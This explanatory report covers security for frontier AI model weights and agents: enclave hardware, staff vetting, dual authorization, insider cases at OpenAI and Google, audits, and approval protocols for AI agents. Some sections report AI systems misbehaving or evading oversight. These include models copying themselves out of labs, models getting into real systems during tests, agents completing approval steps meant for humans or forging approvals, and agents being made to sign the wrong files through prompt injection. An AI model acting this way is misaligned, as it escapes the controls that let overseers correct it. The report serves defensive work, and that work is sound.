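A technician who comes to replace a failed part therefore works under observation, which makes it harder to fit an interposer that reads protected memory. But an escort who has never seen the inside of a server might not recognise an interposer. Escorts therefore need a clean background check and enough knowledge of hardware to tell a repair from an attack.

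Following the rule could require many extra staff. Because every desk with access to the protected network is in a Red Zone, ordinary researchers would also need either the highest clearance or an escort. If 60 researchers without that clearance worked there at once and each custodian could watch five of them, the lab would need 12 custodians on every shift. Giving more people the highest clearance would reduce the need for escorts, but it would also let more people enter unescorted.

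### Signed code and chips that identify themselves

Inside a weight enclave, machines run only software that the lab has specifically authorised. The lab must test and sign code before bringing it in, and nobody may use an interactive coding environment inside. If the administrator's new version fails in the enclave, engineers have to fix it outside, then test and sign it again.

AI models that write and run their own research experiments do so outside the enclaves. These experiments may use code that humans have not fully reviewed, but they run in confined environments with few privileges.

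The chips do part of the checking inside an enclave:

1. Each accelerator starts only with firmware that its manufacturer has signed, and attests to it with a key that the host computer cannot read.
2. Accelerators that work together authenticate one another before they exchange data, without relying on the host.
3. They encrypt the data that travels between them.
4. Each accelerator checks the signature on all code before running it, down to the small programs for individual mathematical operations.

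Signing each small program is still not enough, because an attacker who controls the host might run several approved operations in an order that leaks the weights. The draft calls this a composition attack. The accelerator could prevent it by accepting only approved sequences. Alternatively, the lab could combine operations into larger programs and verify that none of them can leak data, alone or in combination. Thiergart and colleagues consider both approaches promising but list their feasibility for real workloads as an open question.

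### How the staff rules and the hardware depend on each other

The draft requires a lab to test and sign code for its enclaves but doesn't specify how many people must take part. If one employee controls the signing key, the enclave will run whatever that employee signs. A lab can fix this by adding code signing to the actions that need dual authorization.

The hardware in turn limits the damage when vetting fails. One of the draft's strictest measures is a physical cap on how fast data can leave an enclave, which slows a theft even if nobody notices it. The draft doesn't specify the exact limit, but at one megabit per second, for example, copying a one-terabyte weights file would take about 93 days, compared with 13 minutes over the ten-gigabit connection in the earlier example. Monitoring staff would have weeks to notice the theft. The cap works only if the weights are much larger than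 the outputs the lab needs to send.

A cap also means that staff have to carry a full set of weights on encrypted physical media when the lab wants to move it to another enclave. A dishonest employee could then steal a disk much more quickly than they could send the weights out over the network, so it becomes more important to require authorisation for copies and to have a second person present.

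Staff may also have to compensate for weaknesses in current chips. The SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture Overview* points out that memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on protections in the main processor, and that vendors of commercial chips do not claim to stop physical attacks. The Task Force wants accelerators that control their own isolation and resist tampering. These features take years to develop, and a lab has to request them while the chip is being designed. Until such chips are available, two people keeping watch in the room have to provide some of the missing protection.

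Staff at the chip vendor matter too, because accelerators accept firmware that the vendor has signed. The draft extends the sensitivity levels to external developers and tells labs to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them. Even if a test shows that a chip rejects unsigned firmware, someone at the vendor could still sign malicious firmware later. A large vendor may also not want its customers to vet its engineers.

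Hardware does less to protect research ideas, because employees carry them in their heads. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* sets out five parallel levels for protecting these ideas. Level 3 adds formal classification, stricter separation of knowledge and measures against insiders. The top two levels could require intensive vetting and limits on remote work, travel and communication.

### Can a private company vet against a state?

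Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and give this as a reason for dual authorization. They leave open whether private vetting is enough for SL5 or whether a lab would need government help, through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers.

The online edition, updated in June, sets out these options more clearly. In the March version, the vetting control described the disclosure form and the interviews, and added that government involvement might be necessary. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* instead says that people with unescorted access to weight enclaves need vetting in proportion to that access, and offers two ways to provide it:

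- **Government partnership.** The government investigates staff and decides who is suitable, under powers it already has. This gives the strongest assurance, but the government has to take part and may need new legal authority. Its own rules determine how often it repeats the investigation.
- **Private sensitivity levels.** The lab uses the five levels and the 18-to-13-month intervals. It can start without the government, although shared government information would help greatly.

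The Task Force is still developing both options and describes vetting at the highest levels as an active area of research. A lab starting today would have a list of levels but no proven way to vet the custodians on whom the arrangement relies. The overview in the same online edition still requires SenL-5 clearance for Red Zones, but does not include an explanation of how a person vetted by the government would obtain it.

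A government partnership could also shrink the pool of eligible staff, because US security clearances normally require citizenship and AI labs employ many researchers from abroad. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* asks what would count as equivalent screening for people who are not US citizens and for offices in other countries. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* argues against excluding foreign researchers and recommends technology control plans instead. Companies in other industries have used these plans for decades to manage foreign employees' access to export-controlled technology, and vetting is a central part of them.

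State law may rule out some of the monitoring. The Task Force names California's laws on privacy and background checks, and Illinois's law on biometric data, as possible obstacles. These laws affect basic parts of the design, since many labs are in California and a lab might want to use fingerprints to control its doors. The draft does not specify which kinds of monitoring the laws would still allow.

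Under the draft, the lab's own chief security officer or site manager certifies that a Red Zone meets the standard. The Task Force is also unsure how much assurance this gives compared with government accreditation. An officer who reports to the chief executive may find it hard to refuse certification shortly before an important training run.

The draft also counts misaligned or compromised AI models as insiders, because they might sabotage research or try to copy themselves out of the lab. It contains no measures specific to misaligned models yet. Thiergart and colleagues expect many of the defences against states to help, and say future versions will probably address the problem more directly. The cap on outgoing data should work the same way whoever tries to move the weights. Background checks and interviews have no obvious equivalent for a model.

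### Which documents bind anyone?

Neither RAND's framework nor the SL5 draft has legal force. RAND's framework is a research proposal, and the Task Force calls its document a preliminary draft. The *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which has a 2026 edition, also has no legal force. It was written for critical infrastructure of every kind, not for AI labs in particular, so a lab would still need something like the SL5 draft to decide who may handle weights.

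US federal agencies must follow NIST's catalogue. A private AI lab can choose to follow it, and may have to meet parts of it to sell cloud services to the government. Organisations that handle classified information must run an insider threat programme under Executive Order 13587 and the national policy on insider threats, according to NIST. Export-control law can apply even to a lab that has adopted no security standard. Just Security notes that a foreign employee's access to a model may raise compliance questions even if the model is not controlled.

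Contracts can make parts of a voluntary standard binding. The SL5 draft requires labs to write security features into their chip purchase contracts and to make suppliers pass security requirements on to subcontractors. It also requires employees to sign access agreements before they get access, and to renew them at least once a year. A custodian could therefore be legally bound by restrictions that last beyond the job, even though the lab remained free to abandon the standard.

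## What do AI labs do, and what have insider cases shown?

No binding standard governs weight security, so AI labs largely decide for themselves who may access model weights and on what terms. In *Frontier Model Security* (2023), Anthropic argued that two-party control is necessary for every system used to develop, train, host or deploy a lab's most advanced models. Nobody would have standing access to critical production systems. Employees who needed access would request it from a coworker, give a business reason and get it only for a limited time. Anthropic called this "multi-party authorization to AI-critical infrastructure". It pointed out that large technology companies already work this way, and argued that small labs could too.

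The time limit mainly helps against stolen accounts. Suppose the administrator in the running example needs production access for five hours a week. With standing access, a thief who takes over the account can reach production at any of the week's 168 hours. If access is granted only on request, the thief can reach it only during those five hours, about 3% of the week, unless they persuade a coworker to grant more. The limit does much less to stop a dishonest administrator, who can give a plausible reason for access and then copy the weights within minutes.

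Approval under Anthropic's pattern covers a person for a period, whereas approval under the signing rule covers one exact change. A coworker who grants two hours of access to "fix a crash" doesn't control what the administrator types during that time. A lab therefore needs the signing rule for software that handles the weights, and time-limited access for repairs that nobody can specify in advance. Anthropic's post doesn't specify how a machine should check the coworker's consent. If a chat message is enough, anyone who steals the coworker's chat account can approve access, so the server should require a signature from the coworker's security key.

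### What the companies say they have in place

In 2023, Anthropic wrote that it "is implementing" two-party control, but this announcement is not evidence of a working system. Later accounts describe some controls in use. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of AI models that companies use internally, Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 describes binary allowlisting, which lets machines run only approved programs. The report also describes limits on how fast data can leave. RAND's fourth security level requires such limits in hardware, but Anthropic enforces them in the network, where a network administrator might be able to lift them.

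In its Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities, OpenAI promises extra safeguards for any model that reaches or is likely to reach the "Critical" level, even before release. The essay criticises the policy for giving little detail about those safeguards. OpenAI has described other controls in reply to a Reuters investigation that The Indian Express published.

| Control | Company | Status |
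|---|---|---|
| A coworker's approval for time-limited access | Anthropic | Announced in 2023 |
| Machines run only approved programs | Anthropic | In use, by its own account |
| Limits on outgoing data | Anthropic | In use, by its own account |
| Confidential computing for running models | Anthropic | Design principles published with Pattern Labs in 2025 |
| Extra safeguards for "Critical" models before release | OpenAI | Announced, with little detail |
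| Separate, restricted repositories for much of its most sensitive work | OpenAI | In use, by its own account |
| Regular security reviews of internal tools | OpenAI | In use, by its own account |
| Code review before a program can reach sensitive data | Google | In use, by its own account, with exceptions for some machine-learning work |
| Confidential computing for running models | Google | In use for Apple's service, by both companies' accounts |

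Outsiders have tested some of these companies' defences without permission. The security firm Hacktron AI said that in July 2026 three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached some internal systems, including OpenAI's main code repository. OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it had acted to reduce the risk of similar attacks. In October, the start-up Cathedral Systems claimed to have hacked into Anthropic and read Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of its models. Anthropic said the data included business contacts and basic user account records.

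A successful break-in shows that one defence failed, but gives no information about defences the intruders never tried. Anthropic has planned a more systematic check through an independent review with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The plan appears in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which cites "a failure of operational security" as one cause of incidents in which Anthropic's models got into real computer systems during tests.

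### The recorder behind the television

In October 2026, US prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. He has pleaded not guilty, and the case has not gone to trial.

National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* summarises the complaint against the engineer, Alfozan. On 30 September, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder with toilet paper around it, plugged in behind a television in an executive conference room. Its contents were encrypted, and investigators believe it had been there for about two days. Cameras allegedly showed Alfozan near the room several times, although he wasn't permitted to enter it. On 5 October, he allegedly went in and checked behind the television. Later that day, security staff found a similar device in a bag he had left elsewhere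 in the building. The complaint also alleges that he used an internal search tool to look up meeting rooms and executives' locations.

Metz and Mekelburg report in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* that prosecutors later told the court a member of the Saudi royal family had been trying to recruit Alfozan for an AI venture. The prosecutors also listed electronic devices from his home, which his lawyers said monitored heating, water use and the cat's litter box.

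The evidence of spying is much thinner than some headlines suggested. In November, prosecutors said they knew of no evidence that the engineer had spied, taken trade secrets or worked for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. But at a hearing a week later, a prosecutor said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. An engineer may have such material for legitimate reasons. The judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond. The next day, prosecutors asked the court to reverse the order, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence wants a delay.

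OpenAI said it had no indications of improper access to model weights, source code or customer data, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*. If that is right, two-person approval for access to the weights would have made no difference, because a recorder captures what executives say aloud. The relevant controls are a door that opens only for listed people and regular searches of the room for devices. Staff found this recorder quickly, within about two days.

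If the internal search tool answers any employee's questions about executives' movements, it can help someone plan where to put a recorder. The company could limit the tool's answers to what each employee's job requires, and alert the security team when someone repeatedly asks about executives' meetings. Records of those searches and camera footage from outside a restricted room would look more suspicious together than either would alone. In its insider threat control, NIST asks organisations to connect records in this way.

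### Code that most engineers could read

According to The Indian Express, some OpenAI staff had been raising security concerns with top executives and the board since before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Five people familiar with the matter described the complaints. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, and anyone with access to it could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their work. Much of the research documentation was on GitHub and in Slack. Three of the people also said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools, such as the isolated environments where researchers test new models.

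OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the shared repository contains only part of its code, without the weights or critical details of its models, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. These statements don't necessarily contradict the five people, who were partly describing past practice. Neither side has published evidence that settles how much an ordinary engineer can see today. Hacktron's claim to have reached the shared repository suggests that at least some outsiders could see the same material.

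Approval rules for weights do not cover any of this material. The signing rule controls who may put software into service, and code review controls who may change the source, but neither requires anyone's consent to read it. Reading also needs only one dishonest or compromised person. If $n$ people can read a document and each has an independent chance $p$ of being compromised in a year, the chance that at least one of them is compromised is

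$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With the same illustrative 1% as before, this probability is 18% for a team of 20 and more than 99.99% for a company of 1,000. Restricting who can read a document therefore protects secrecy more than a strict quorum on the weights does. A competitor who learns how a lab trains its models may not need the weights, and someone planning to steal the weights would learn a lot from the source code of the key service.

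The size and complexity of OpenAI's repository may once have deterred some intruders. AI agents can now search that much code, so a lab can no longer rely on thieves struggling to find what they want.

### A contractor's access to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a few large companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Later that month, Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised users had gained access. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* quotes Anthropic confirming that it was investigating a report of access through one of its vendors. The company said it had so far found no sign of a breach beyond the vendor's environment.

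The group got in through a person who had permission to work with Anthropic's models under a contract with a third party, according to The Insider's *Anthropic расследует утечку доступа к своей закрытой сверхмощной ИИ-модели*. A security executive quoted there thought the incident was probably a misuse of access rather than a conventional hack. *Closing the AI Security Gap* calls it a reported breach of Anthropic's systems and says the group gained access on the day the limited release began, but Anthropic has not described it as a breach of its systems.

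The group apparently could send questions to Mythos but did not have its weights, so two-person approval for copying weights would not have applied. Anthropic could end that access by closing the account, but a thief with the weights could run the model indefinitely without Anthropic's monitoring.

Anthropic could instead have required each contractor to enrol a personal security key in front of a witness, and a second person to approve every name on the list. That would stop the vendor's staff from sharing a password, but a contractor could still log in properly and let friends type the questions. Accepting logins only from attested computers that the vendor manages would make sharing harder, and monitoring might catch the rest, for instance when one account is busy around the clock. A lab that depends on vendors also has to put these requirements into its contracts, as the SL5 draft recommends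 for suppliers.

### Linwei Ding's two thousand pages

The case against Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, has gone further in court than the others. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* summarises the trial evidence. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential information to his personal Google Cloud account. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer. Meanwhile, he was in talks to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and he later founded his own company in China. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

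A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets from Google. In August, the judge threw out the seven espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stand, although Ding is appealing, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports.

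Binary Authorization for Borg did not protect Google from Ding, because it checks programs and he copied documents with an account that was allowed to read them.

A cap on outgoing data would not have stopped him either, because it delays only large files. If the pages took up 200 megabytes, sending them over a one-megabit-per-second connection would take about 27 minutes. Prosecutors said he moved more than 500 files over roughly a year, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. That is about ten a week, which is hard to distinguish from normal work by volume alone.

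The relevant control restricts where confidential files can go, for example by blocking uploads to personal accounts or requiring a second person to approve them. Ding sent the files to another Google service, so a rule that covered only traffic leaving Google might have let them through. The software has to distinguish an employee's personal account from the company's own.

Google noticed when Ding transferred another batch of files while he was in China, according to HuffPost's *Ex-Google Engineer Charged With Stealing A.I. Secrets For Chinese Companies*. By then he had been taking files for about a year and a half. Less than a week after Google asked him about the transfer, he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing. A company should therefore suspend a suspect's access before questioning them, and a second approver should not be able to delay the suspension.

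The indictment also alleged that another employee scanned Ding's badge at his office to make him appear to be there while he was in China. Google officials discovered this on surveillance footage after he had resigned, according to ABC News' *Ex-Google software engineer charged with stealing AI technology*. A badge record shows only where the badge was, much as a signature shows only which key signed. A fingerprint reader at the door would have made the deception harder. Comparing badge records with login locations would cost less, and would work whenever an employee connects from abroad while their badge is recorded at the office.

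On 1 September 2026, the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, though each trade-secret count carries a maximum of ten years. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge considered too low. An insider may find the risk of a sentence this short acceptable, so a lab shouldn't count on the threat of prison to deter theft.

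### What an outside auditor could check

Most of what the public knows about these controls comes from the companies that run them or from people who have fallen out with those companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits of leading AI developers, with access to confidential information. Auditors would check a company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the applicable rules and industry best practice. The proposal covers theft of models and user data, and includes models that a company uses only internally.

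Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors see more confidential material and examine the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

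To verify that no administrator can release the weights key alone, an auditor can submit a harmless software version with only one signature and check that the key service rejects it. The auditor learns more from this test than from reading the policy and interviewing the approvers, which shows only what is supposed to happen. The auditor can also use the approvers' public keys to check every signature on every past version of the approved list, and compare the list with the witnessed log.

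Checking all the signatures is practical because a computer can do it. Judging whether reviewers did their job takes a person, so the auditor has to take a sample. If a fraction $f$ of approvals were careless and the auditor examines $s$ of them at random, the chance of including at least one careless approval is about

$$1 - (1-f)^s$$

A random sample of 300 approvals has a 95% chance of including at least one careless approval if one in a hundred was careless, but only a 3% chance if one in ten thousand was. A sample can therefore reveal bad habits but will usually miss a single malicious change. The auditor should also choose some cases deliberately, such as emergency overrides and approvals at odd hours.

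An auditor can confirm that the key service follows its rules, but cannot prove that nobody copied the weights before the rules took effect. The administrator could also show the auditor one key service and run another. Hardware attestation helps with the second problem by letting the auditor verify what software runs on the servers that hold the weights.

Audit findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, and want findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. An auditor could include the measurement of the examined software in a finding about the key service. Everyone could then see that the finding no longer applies once the service attests to a different measurement.

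An auditor who depends on a company's fees may hesitate to report a failure. The proposal would require auditors to disclose financial ties and would impose waiting periods on people who move between auditing and the industry. It also calls for other ways to pay auditors. To get companies to accept audits, Brundage and colleagues suggest making audits a condition of government contracts, particularly in areas such as health and defence. In 2023, Anthropic proposed that government contracts also require two-party control and secure software development.

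### Research speed and power over staff

Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so intense. He was describing a real pressure, since a lab that makes researchers wait for approvals may fall behind one that does not. Labs also use openness to attract staff, and it lets researchers get ideas from one another's work.

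Anthropic said in 2023 that security sometimes interferes with productivity but that creative arrangements can limit the effect. It gave no measurements. The effect depends largely on how often people have to request access. If a researcher requests access three times a day and waits ten minutes each time, waiting takes up about 6% of an eight-hour day. A single request each morning for the whole day's access reduces that to about 2%, but a thief who gets into the account can then use that access all day.

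*Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests giving the strictest protection to internal models that pose more risk than the company's best public model. These include versions without safety training and models that researchers have deliberately taught to misbehave. Work on other models could continue as before. The essay also recommends surveying staff about how new controls would affect their work, because proposals that ignore this disruption tend to fail. Both suggestions seem sensible, though a lab would have to keep the riskier models out of ordinary experiments.

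Access controls also give managers power over staff. Researchers need access to a model to study it, so a manager could punish a critic by refusing their requests. The manager could also see everything that employee had been reading in the request log. Secrecy between teams also makes it harder for employees to notice weak security and warn the board about it.

Anthropic's pattern partly avoids this because a coworker, who need not be a manager, grants the access. A lab could go further by letting any qualified person outside the employee's reporting line approve a request, and by recording refusals and the reasons for them. The auditors that Brundage and colleagues propose would interview staff, who could then report abuses to someone the company does not employ.

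Governments can also use access controls to exclude people. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide, and its own foreign employees lost access too, according to *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June, but it could impose a similar one on another model.

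The same article recommends that the government publish a clear framework for vetting foreign employees based on the risk of each person's access. It notes that a presidential memorandum from the same month already lists helping to vet personnel as one way agencies may support AI companies. With published criteria, researchers could find out before taking a job whether they would be allowed to do it, and could challenge a refusal that broke the rules.

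## What changes when AI agents request actions or write code?

Vetting employees and limiting their access does not cover the software that acts in their name. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by operating other programs, often works through a person's accounts. If the administrator in the running example asks an agent to deploy the new inference version, the agent can propose the new hash from the administrator's own computer. It can do this in a session the administrator opened that morning, so the log will record a valid login by the right employee.

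Agents also write much of the code that reviewers have to judge, and it arrives faster than people can read it. A request or an approval may now come from a program instead of a colleague.

### Logins that an agent can use

*Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) reports that companies already have more than 80 machine identities, such as accounts held by programs, for every human one. It also notes that a NIST centre began a project on identity and authorisation for AI agents in 2026, so official guidance may follow.

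An agent is fairly easy to recognise when it has its own account, but not when it uses a person's. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) reports that some banks have begun to block agents or limit them to read-only access, because they cannot tell an agent the customer authorised from a rogue one. Most of the AI models the researchers tested sometimes completed an approval step meant for a person, even when no attacker was involved.

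Many agent programs pause before a risky action and wait for the user to click to approve it. The click reaches the program as a signal from other software on the same computer, so an agent with enough control of that computer could send the signal itself. Restricting the agent's permissions makes this harder, but the software that enforces those restrictions also runs on that computer.

### Why approval needs a device the agent cannot reach

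Breckenridge and colleagues prove a theorem about this weakness. The three parties in their model are a human, a platform and a service. The platform is the human's computer, which the agent may control completely. The service, such as the key service in the running example, carries out an action only after the human approves it. Every message between the human and the service passes through the platform.

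At enrolment, the service obtains a verification key $vk$. For each proposed action $m$, it later receives a proof $\pi$ and calculates $\mathrm{Verify}(vk, m, \pi)$, which is 1 if it accepts the proof and 0 if it rejects it. The protocol is complete if the service accepts whenever everybody follows the rules and the human approves. It is approval-binding if no adversary can produce an acceptable proof for anything else:

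$$\mathrm{Verify}(vk, m, \pi) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the human saw } m \text{ and approved it}$$

A useful protocol needs both properties, since a service that rejected every request would be approval-binding.

A protocol involving only a human, an agent and a service cannot both accept every approval from an honest human and reject every request the human has not approved. The agent can run a copy of the human's part in software, pass it the service's messages, have it answer yes, and send its answers back. The service receives exactly what an honest human would have sent, so a protocol that accepts honest approvals must accept these answers too, even though the real human never saw the request.

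The proof assumes that the human and the service share no secret at the start. A password would not help for long, because the agent would learn it the first time the human typed it. The result would hold even if the human could do cryptography mentally, because the agent could imitate that too.

Breckenridge and colleagues prove that adding a trusted device outside the agent's control makes a secure protocol possible exactly when the device has a protected link to both the human and the service. The link to the human is protected if the device can show the human something the agent cannot read, or if the human can send the device something the agent cannot forge. The link to the service is protected if the service can send the device a message the agent cannot read, or if the device can send the service a message the agent cannot forge.

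A device with a private screen can display the requested action next to a fresh code, which the human types into the computer to approve the action. The agent sees the code only after the human has agreed. A device with only a button needs a screen that the agent cannot alter, because the human has no other way to check which action a press will approve.

If an approver enrols a device through an office computer that an agent controls, the agent can replace the device's public key with one of its own before it reaches the service. The agent can then sign approvals without the device, however secure the device is. A device enrolled this way therefore has to attest that it created the key, so that the service can reject the agent's substitute.

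Breckenridge and colleagues assume that the service already knows whose device it is, so a company still has to enrol its approvers in person.

### Approvers who want the agent to approve for them

Some approvers will be tempted to let an agent approve requests for them, and then blame the agent if something goes wrong. To prevent this, the device must also stop its owner from copying the key off it. Breckenridge and colleagues call a protocol "strong" if it works even when the human tries to delegate, and "weak" if it relies on the human not to. The table gives some of their assessments.

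| Device | Shows the action on a screen the agent cannot alter | Attests that it created the key | Owner cannot copy the key | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wultra Talisman, a token with a screen and keypad | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Ledger wallet with an app built for approvals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Ledger wallet with a key the owner can restore from a recovery phrase | Yes | Yes | No | Weak |
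| Ordinary security key | No | Yes | Yes | None |
| Phone app that sends approval prompts | Yes, giving its maker the benefit of the doubt | Not in a way the service can check | Yes | None |
| Emailed code | No | No | No | None |

The second row describes what Ledger's hardware could support, not what its current apps do. The row for ordinary security keys matters most to an AI company, because its approvers probably carry them already. An agent running on their computers could deceive those approvers in the same way that the altered web page deceived Bybit's signers.

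Strong protection still allows an approver to sign without looking. It only removes the excuse that an agent did it.

### Countersign

Breckenridge and colleagues built a prototype called Countersign that uses an ordinary phone as the trusted device. It works in four steps:

1. The phone's secure hardware generates a key. The service receives evidence, traceable to Google or Apple, that a genuine copy of the app holds it.
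2. The service sends the proposed action to the phone, and the app displays it.
3. The approver presents a fingerprint or face.
4. The phone signs exactly the text it displayed, and the service checks the signature.

The system's core is about 800 lines of code on the server and 150 in each of the two phone apps, few enough for a careful reviewer to read in full.

A phone is less trustworthy than a dedicated token, because its operating system draws the screen. On Android, the app blocks other programs from drawing over the approval text and requests a new check of the phone from Google at every approval. That check can miss an attack made on the operating system since the phone last started. Android's secure hardware enforces the fingerprint rule and attests to it. On an iPhone, the service has to rely on the app's report that the rule is enforced, and it cannot tell whether someone has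 removed Apple's restrictions on the phone.

Android used to offer something better, a confirmation screen drawn by the secure hardware. Google withdrew it because few developers used it and it cost a lot to maintain. Breckenridge and colleagues want phone makers to provide such a screen again.

The guarantee does not cover whether approvers read and understand a request, how the service words it, or which actions need approval. An agent could block or reorder some approvals so that individually harmless steps cause damage together.

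Careless approval is a greater risk with agents because an agent can submit the same request repeatedly. If an approver signs 2% of requests unread, a single harmful request has a 2% chance of getting through. If an agent submits 50 differently worded versions of that request, the chance that at least one gets through is 64%, assuming that the approver's lapses are independent and that nobody reacts to the earlier attempts. The key service should therefore limit how many requests an agent can submit, and alert someone when an agent resubmits a rejected request in another form.

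Countersign protects actions on a remote service. Breckenridge and colleagues leave open how to protect the infrastructure that runs AI models, where an agent may be able to control its own oversight. They suggest starting with a service isolated from the agent, for instance in protected hardware. The key service in the running example could be that service, as long as no agent can change its software or its list of approvers without human signatures.

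### Three other ways to limit agents

*Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) covers agents that sign files and code using a key in an HSM or similar device. The hardware stops an agent from copying the key but signs any request that arrives in a valid session. An attacker can exploit this by hiding instructions in text that the agent reads (prompt injection). In tests with the key protected and the other safeguards off, hidden instructions made agents sign the wrong file in 16 of 72 attempts.

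In one design, the operator hashes the intended file before the agent starts. A program in front of the keystore compares each signing request with that hash and rejects any that don't match. If the operator didn't hash a file beforehand, the program prompts a person for approval and rejects the request if there is no reply. With all the safeguards on, none of 144 attacks succeeded, compared with 18.1% without them.

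The administrator in the running example could commit to the hash of a finished build and let an agent handle the rest. If the agent still has to write the fix, no hash exists yet, so a person has to decide later. The hash comparison runs in ordinary software, and Sambrook and Sovio exclude attackers who control the operating system beneath it. A company should therefore run that software on a machine the agent cannot reach.

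Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, addresses what happens after a monitoring system stops an agent and has no authority to restart it. The system assembles evidence $E$, including the time, the cause and a hash of the agent's recent actions. A named person writes a decision $D$ with reasons and limits. In the version for several people, at least $k$ of $n$ must each sign the same pair:

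$$\sigma_i = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk_i}(E \,\|\, D)$$

Nobody can later change the evidence or the decision without invalidating the signatures. None of 2,000 attempts to meet a threshold of two with one genuine key succeeded. This is unsurprising, because the test mainly confirms that the program checks signatures correctly.

Fernandez describes the record as a tool for accountability, not access control. It shows whose key approved a restart, but it does not protect against a dishonest signer or a stolen key. The evidence comes from the system that stopped the agent, so if the agent has corrupted that system, several people may put valid signatures on a false account.

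Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure*, take the most restrictive approach. They work at Microsoft and describe a scheme for a large cloud provider's network equipment. Each agent carries two identities, its own and that of the person it works for. It can do only what the person, the agent's role and the current task all permit:

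$$P = P_{\text{person}} \cap P_{\text{agent}} \cap P_{\text{task}}$$

An agent may read data from the production network but may not change anything there. If it finds a fault, it can recommend a playbook, which is a fixed sequence of steps that people have already reviewed and tested. The riskiest changes need approval from several people, and agents cannot start that approval process, however reliable they have been.

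Malik and colleagues report that the scheme ran for eight months with more than 20 agents and no unauthorised changes, and that it detected 47 attempts to gain extra privileges and blocked them all. These are the developers' own figures, and they exclude any undetected attempts. The scheme also requires the person to have an active session, which is awkward when an agent has to deal with a fault at night.

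Barring agents from starting approval requests would spare approvers a flood of them. This works only if the key service can verify who started each request, so the administrator should have to sign each one on a device with its own screen. The administrator might still submit whatever the agent recommends, but approvers would then have a colleague to question.

Of these designs, only the one by Breckenridge and colleagues keeps its guarantee when an agent controls the approver's whole computer. The others are useful additions. A company could commit to hashes for routine deployments, ban agents from proposing changes to the approved list, and require signed records for restarting an agent.

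### More code than people can read

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The figure is self-reported and does not measure how closely engineers directed the work.

The volume of code has also grown. Anthropic says its engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. An engineer who used to review 100 lines in an hour would now have to review 800 in the same hour, which leaves 4.5 seconds a line instead of 36. Human review has become the bottleneck at the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

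*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied developers at a company that had introduced a "2x mandate", in effect a demand to double output. By the time AI was writing about 90% of proposed changes, the number of changes had risen to 3.1 times its early 2025 level. The number of reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times its early 2025 level, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

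The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. For every 100 changes at the start, there were later 310, so the number with no human review rose about ninefold, from 11 to about 99. Over the same period, the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Approvals without any comment also roughly doubled, though the reviewers may still have read the code.

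When people reviewed AI-written changes, they seem to have done so seriously. After the mandate, these changes received about 9% more human comments than others and took about 20% longer from first review to merging, controlling for author, month and size. The greater danger was that many changes bypassed human review. The study covers one company, and a comparison over time cannot fully separate the effect of AI from that of the mandate or other changes in the same period.

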